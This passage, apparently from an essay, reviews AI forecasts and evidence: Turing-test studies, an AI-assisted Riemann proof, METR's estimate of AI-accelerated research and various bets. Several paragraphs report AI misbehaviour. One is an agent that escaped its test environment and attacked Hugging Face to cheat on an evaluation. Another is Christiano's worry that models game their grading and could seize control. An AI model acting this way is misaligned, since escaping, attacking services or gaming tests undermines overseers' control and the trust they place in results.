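The organisers had taken their standard from Turing's 1950 remark that, by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machines that imitate particular people, points out that this was a prediction, not the pass mark.

Forecasters favour Kurzweil, but by widely different margins. Barnett (2020) put the bet to users of the forecasting site Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and by the end of October 2025 the 525 who had answered put the chance of a pass at 85 per cent. Traders in Manifold's play-money market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him a 60 per cent chance in July 2025. A similar market, listed on *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, stood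 at 52 per cent that November. These figures are about a year old, so they don't reflect the systems of 2026. The lower figures may reflect the chance that a capable machine exists but fails the committee's test.

### Fifteen minutes and two hours

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a much more careful experiment than the one in 2014. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. The 284 participants, students and people recruited online, played 1,023 games. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that the journal version, published in May 2026, added fifteen-minute games with 205 new participants.

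The table shows how often judges chose the machine over the person. A score of 50 per cent means they could not tell the two apart.

| System | 5 minutes, playing a character | 5 minutes, no character | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 21% | Not tested |
| ELIZA (a 1960s chatbot) | Not applicable | 23% | 17% |

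In the longer games, GPT-5 and LLaMa had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When models didn't have those instructions, judges usually spotted the machine. GPT-5's lower score could come from the longer conversation or from the change of model, but LLaMa played in both experiments and scored the same, which suggests that ten more minutes helped the judges very little.

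These results don't decide the bet, because only the foundation's own test counts, and it is far more demanding. Each judge in the fifteen-minute game divides the time between two conversations, so the machine is questioned for about seven and a half minutes. In the bet, each judge questions it for two hours. Most judges in the experiment made small talk, but Kapor or his representative will help choose the judges for the bet and can look for people who know how these systems fail. Jones and Bergen listed longer tests and expert judges as topics for later research.

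*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into three-minute group chats of four and asked everyone to pick out the humans. Participants sometimes mistook models for people, but human habits remained partly recognisable, which suggests that models can still be told apart from people to some extent. With so few people, the study is more a trial of the method than a measurement.

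Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, recruited 3,824 people and showed judges two written answers to a question about a short story, one from a person and one from a model. They scored the judges on a scale where zero means guessing. Against GPT-4, people scored 1.36 when they had to find the machine's answer and 1.10 when they had to find the person's. Against GPT-5, those scores fell to 0.77 and 0.27. When GPT-5 was the judge, it scored about 2 on both tasks, using clues such as dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors.

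So the evidence is often in the text, but people are getting worse at noticing it. This matters for the bet because its rules exclude any human participant whose intelligence is enhanced by a machine, even one outside the body. Judges therefore can't ask an AI for help, which would make them much harder to fool. But Zhao and colleagues used single written answers, and a judge with two hours can ask follow-up questions.

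It is less clear what a pass would prove. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, judges took spelling mistakes, gaps in knowledge and an informal tone as signs of a person. Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" instead of intelligence. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a Cambridge research centre's summary of an article in *Science*, reports that AI researchers largely gave up the test as a formal benchmark years ago. Kurzweil could therefore lose his $20,000 because a judge notices odd punctuation, even if machines by then do most of the intellectual work he had in mind.

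### Text instead of brain scans

The systems in these tests were developed without the brain-scanning research that Kurzweil expected to produce them. Developers train a large neural network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. They then train it further on people's ratings of its answers, and on mathematics and programming problems where a computer can check the result. The basic idea of neural networks does come from neurons, but it dates from the 1940s.

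Kurzweil was right that computing power would matter and that machines would learn by reading, a method he had mentioned as a possible shortcut. Kapor underestimated how much machines could learn from text. Millions of people have written about their toothaches, quarrels and favourite foods, and a model trained on enough of this writing can describe a toothache convincingly without having had one.

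Kapor's argument holds up better for physical skill. A robot can learn little about how hard to grip a shirt from a written description of folding one, and robots have nothing like the internet's supply of text to learn from. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but they do one task on roads that companies have studied closely. Household robots still need help with ordinary chores. The Manifold page that showed Kurzweil's chance at 60 per cent also showed a market on the "coffee test", in which a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. Traders put the chance of a robot passing before 2029 at 39 per cent. They thought a machine was more likely to impersonate a person for two hours than to pass the coffee test, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

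### The Riemann hypothesis and Vinge's limit

Vinge's limit of 2030 is for greater-than-human intelligence, which already exists in some fields. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a precise limit on how far the prime numbers can stray from their average spacing, and it remained unproved for 167 years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it.

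The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day. On the day of the announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Their solution is stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

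According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This looks like the third of Vinge's four routes, the close partnership of people and computers. If this collaboration is enough to count, Vinge's forecast has come true four years early.

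A machine that outperforms every mathematician but cannot clear a table probably doesn't fulfill Vinge's forecast. In 1993 he wrote that people with good workstations could get perfect scores on intelligence tests, but he did not say the Singularity had arrived. He expected superhuman intelligence to end the human era, and by that standard his forecast remains open until 2030.

The proof also bears on Vinge's argument with Hanson about whether people could follow the work of greater minds. Hanson thought they could if someone explained it. So far people know that the hypothesis is true, but nobody has managed to explain the proof fully. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". But the proof is only weeks old, and mathematicians have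 often found short proofs of results whose first proofs were very long.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines to help design better machines, and there is now evidence that they do. On 5 November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

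Five days later Anthropic said it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

Doubling the pace once does not show that an explosion has begun, since the pace might settle at the new level. In Moravec's equation for people and computers doing research together, the pace reaches twice the human-only rate exactly one doubling time, measured at the old pace, before the singularity. By METR's earlier measurements, the length of the software tasks that AI could complete had been doubling every few months. Taken literally, the equation with that doubling time would put the singularity in the first half of 2027.

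Moravec came to distrust the assumption behind that equation, and AI also gave some help in developing the models of the earlier period. The comparison is still worth making because it will soon be out of date. If at the end of 2027 models are still improving at about twice the old pace, AI research is not following Moravec's curve.

### Hofstadter, Hinton and the forecasters

In 2008, Douglas Hofstadter doubted that the singularity would come within the next couple of centuries. By 2023 he had changed his mind, and he said in an interview that language models might soon leave people as far behind as people have left cockroaches. He had spent his career arguing that thought depends on loops in which a mind keeps turning back on itself. Language models pass signals through their layers in one direction to produce each word, and he had not believed that anything so simple could do what they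 were doing.

One could defend Hofstadter's old theory by pointing out that a language model processes each word it has produced before generating the next, which is a kind of loop. Hofstadter took little comfort from such arguments, and the speed of progress frightened him more than the failure of his theory.

Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped invent the methods, changed his mind for a different reason. He told *The New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away, or more. He had built neural networks partly to learn how the brain works and had assumed the brain's way of learning was better. Then he noticed that models with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain held far more knowledge than any person. Thousands of copies of one model can also learn different things and share them at once. Kurzweil had made this second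 point in 2001 about his speech-recognition software.

Both men were reacting to what the programs could do, whereas Kurzweil had extrapolated a trend. Their testimony carries some weight because they gave up views they had held in public for decades. But Hinton had been wrong about the pace of his own field, and his new estimate could be wrong too.

Benjamin Todd reviewed recent forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The best general forecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but by his count they passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of the year, but it reached 94 per cent by September. Company leaders came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic.

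This is good evidence that people underestimate AI progress over a year or two. It is weaker evidence about 2045, because forecasters tend to ask about things that are easy to count, such as revenue and test scores, and those have changed fastest.

*Forbes Australia* reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. A model that is very good at this might eventually find that the surest way to get a high score is to take control from the people grading it.

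Moravec had expected machines with human goals to take over across generations by being cheaper workers. The takeover Christiano describes would be much quicker and would leave humanity no heirs. His forecast of "high risk" is hard to score, because if people are still in charge at the end of 2029, he may have been wrong or the world may have been lucky.

### Past it, in it, on the eve of it

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said several times that the singularity is near or has begun. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," though he found the result less strange than he had expected. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reported that people hotly debated the claim on social media. In July 2026, Altman went further in a podcast: "We are now, like, in the singularity." In another podcast, released on 6 December,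 he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity".

These three statements are in the wrong order, since they describe the Singularity as already passed, then as under way, then as yet to begin. Altman was speaking loosely, but the word is vague enough to allow that. Kurzweil tied his Singularity to a date and a quantity of computing, whereas Altman's version is so gradual that almost any month of impressive progress can count as part of it.

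His claim in July came days after an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its testing environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, quotes Brian Jackson, an industry analyst, who did not think the incident proved the claim, because the models were still working on a task that people had given them and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jackson would want to see AI choosing its own goals and sustaining itself. Jackson's description of the incident is fair, but it would not reassure Christiano, who worries about models that cheat to finish a task.

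Altman's tone had changed by December. Sanders's *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026) reports that he was not very confident that people would be safe if companies let AI improve itself without restraint, and that he wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go. He said he could not make a confident prediction about 2029. Because he runs an AI company, his request for limits on his own business is harder to discount than his promises of nanobots, space elevators and an end to the common cold, although rules that bind every company may benefit the leading one.

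### Marcus, and the gap between tests and work

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has been a persistent critic of the belief that larger neural networks will produce human-level AI. In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", an essay published in *Nautilus* in March 2022, he argued that networks learn to imitate patterns in their data without a reliable model of the world, so they make confident mistakes that greater size would not fix. He wanted developers to combine them with the older kind of AI, which manipulates symbols according to exact rules. In September 2025 he argued in *The New York Times* that GPT-5 had been a disappointment and that the industry should stop relying on size alone.

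The title of the 2022 essay has aged badly, since ChatGPT came out eight months later and models have kept improving. The essay's proposed remedy, combining neural networks with symbolic systems, looks much better. A neural network working with a symbolic checker produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and without the checker nobody could have trusted 17 million lines of argument from a program that sometimes produces false statements. Proponents of scaling reply that the network contributed the ideas and the checker only confirmed them. Both sides are right about the part they emphasize, but they disagree about which part had been limiting progress.

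In December 2024 Marcus also bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that no AI would be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. Brundage gave him odds of ten to one, and so needed a chance of winning of about 91 per cent to break even on average.

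In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the historical case for their argument a year earlier, noting that factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

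The three also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This is a strong reply to much of the evidence for a nearby singularity. A computer can check a proof in Lean, and METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks. No comparable check exists for running a hospital or settling a strike, so developers cannot train a model on millions of graded attempts at either.

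The main difficulty for their view is that AI research includes many checkable tasks. If models can speed up that research enough, researchers might find a way to train for open-ended work sooner than the history of electricity suggests. Nobody yet knows how far skill at checkable tasks carries over. Kapoor and his co-authors want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient without waiting for an answer. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

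*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet, made in August 2026, on whether AI's economic effects will be slow. The philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if American output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15 per cent above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win if it doesn't. The first group staked $60,000 against $240,000, so they come out ahead on average if the chance of such growth is above 20 per cent, and they could accept the bet even if they thought it unlikely.

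They might not win the bet even if the future Altman predicts arrives. He told the podcast in December that AI would make things so cheap that measured output might fall while people's lives got much better. If he is right, and Kurzweil would agree with him, the economic figures could look ordinary during a singularity, and sceptics would reasonably ask for other evidence.

### What would count as 2045

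Kurzweil's forecast for his last date requires people to merge with intelligent machines as well as build them. Nobody has built the tiny robots he expected to explore living brains in the 2020s and later connect them to computers. Machine intelligence is on or ahead of his schedule, but the technology for the merger is well behind.

Kurzweil now advises Subsense, which works on connecting brains to computers, but he has also begun to describe the merger more broadly. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he says that people have already put language and purpose inside a machine, and that this is "a way of us expanding who we are". If using a machine that people built counts as expanding oneself, the merger began long before computers and the prediction can hardly be wrong. His 2005 prediction that the machine part would do most of the thinking was bolder and easier to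 test.

The amount of expansion is just as hard to define. Kurzweil now speaks of people becoming a million times more intelligent by 2045, but nobody has a unit for measuring such an increase. Anyone could at least check his 2005 comparison between new computers and human brains.

The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Fortune contrasts with him, argues that even if the implants worked, the person who remains after too many changes may not be the one who started. On her view, people who enhance themselves may end their own lives without knowing it. Unlike Penrose's objection to Moravec's surgery, hers does not depend on awareness fading, so it would apply even if the person who woke up were delighted with the new mind.
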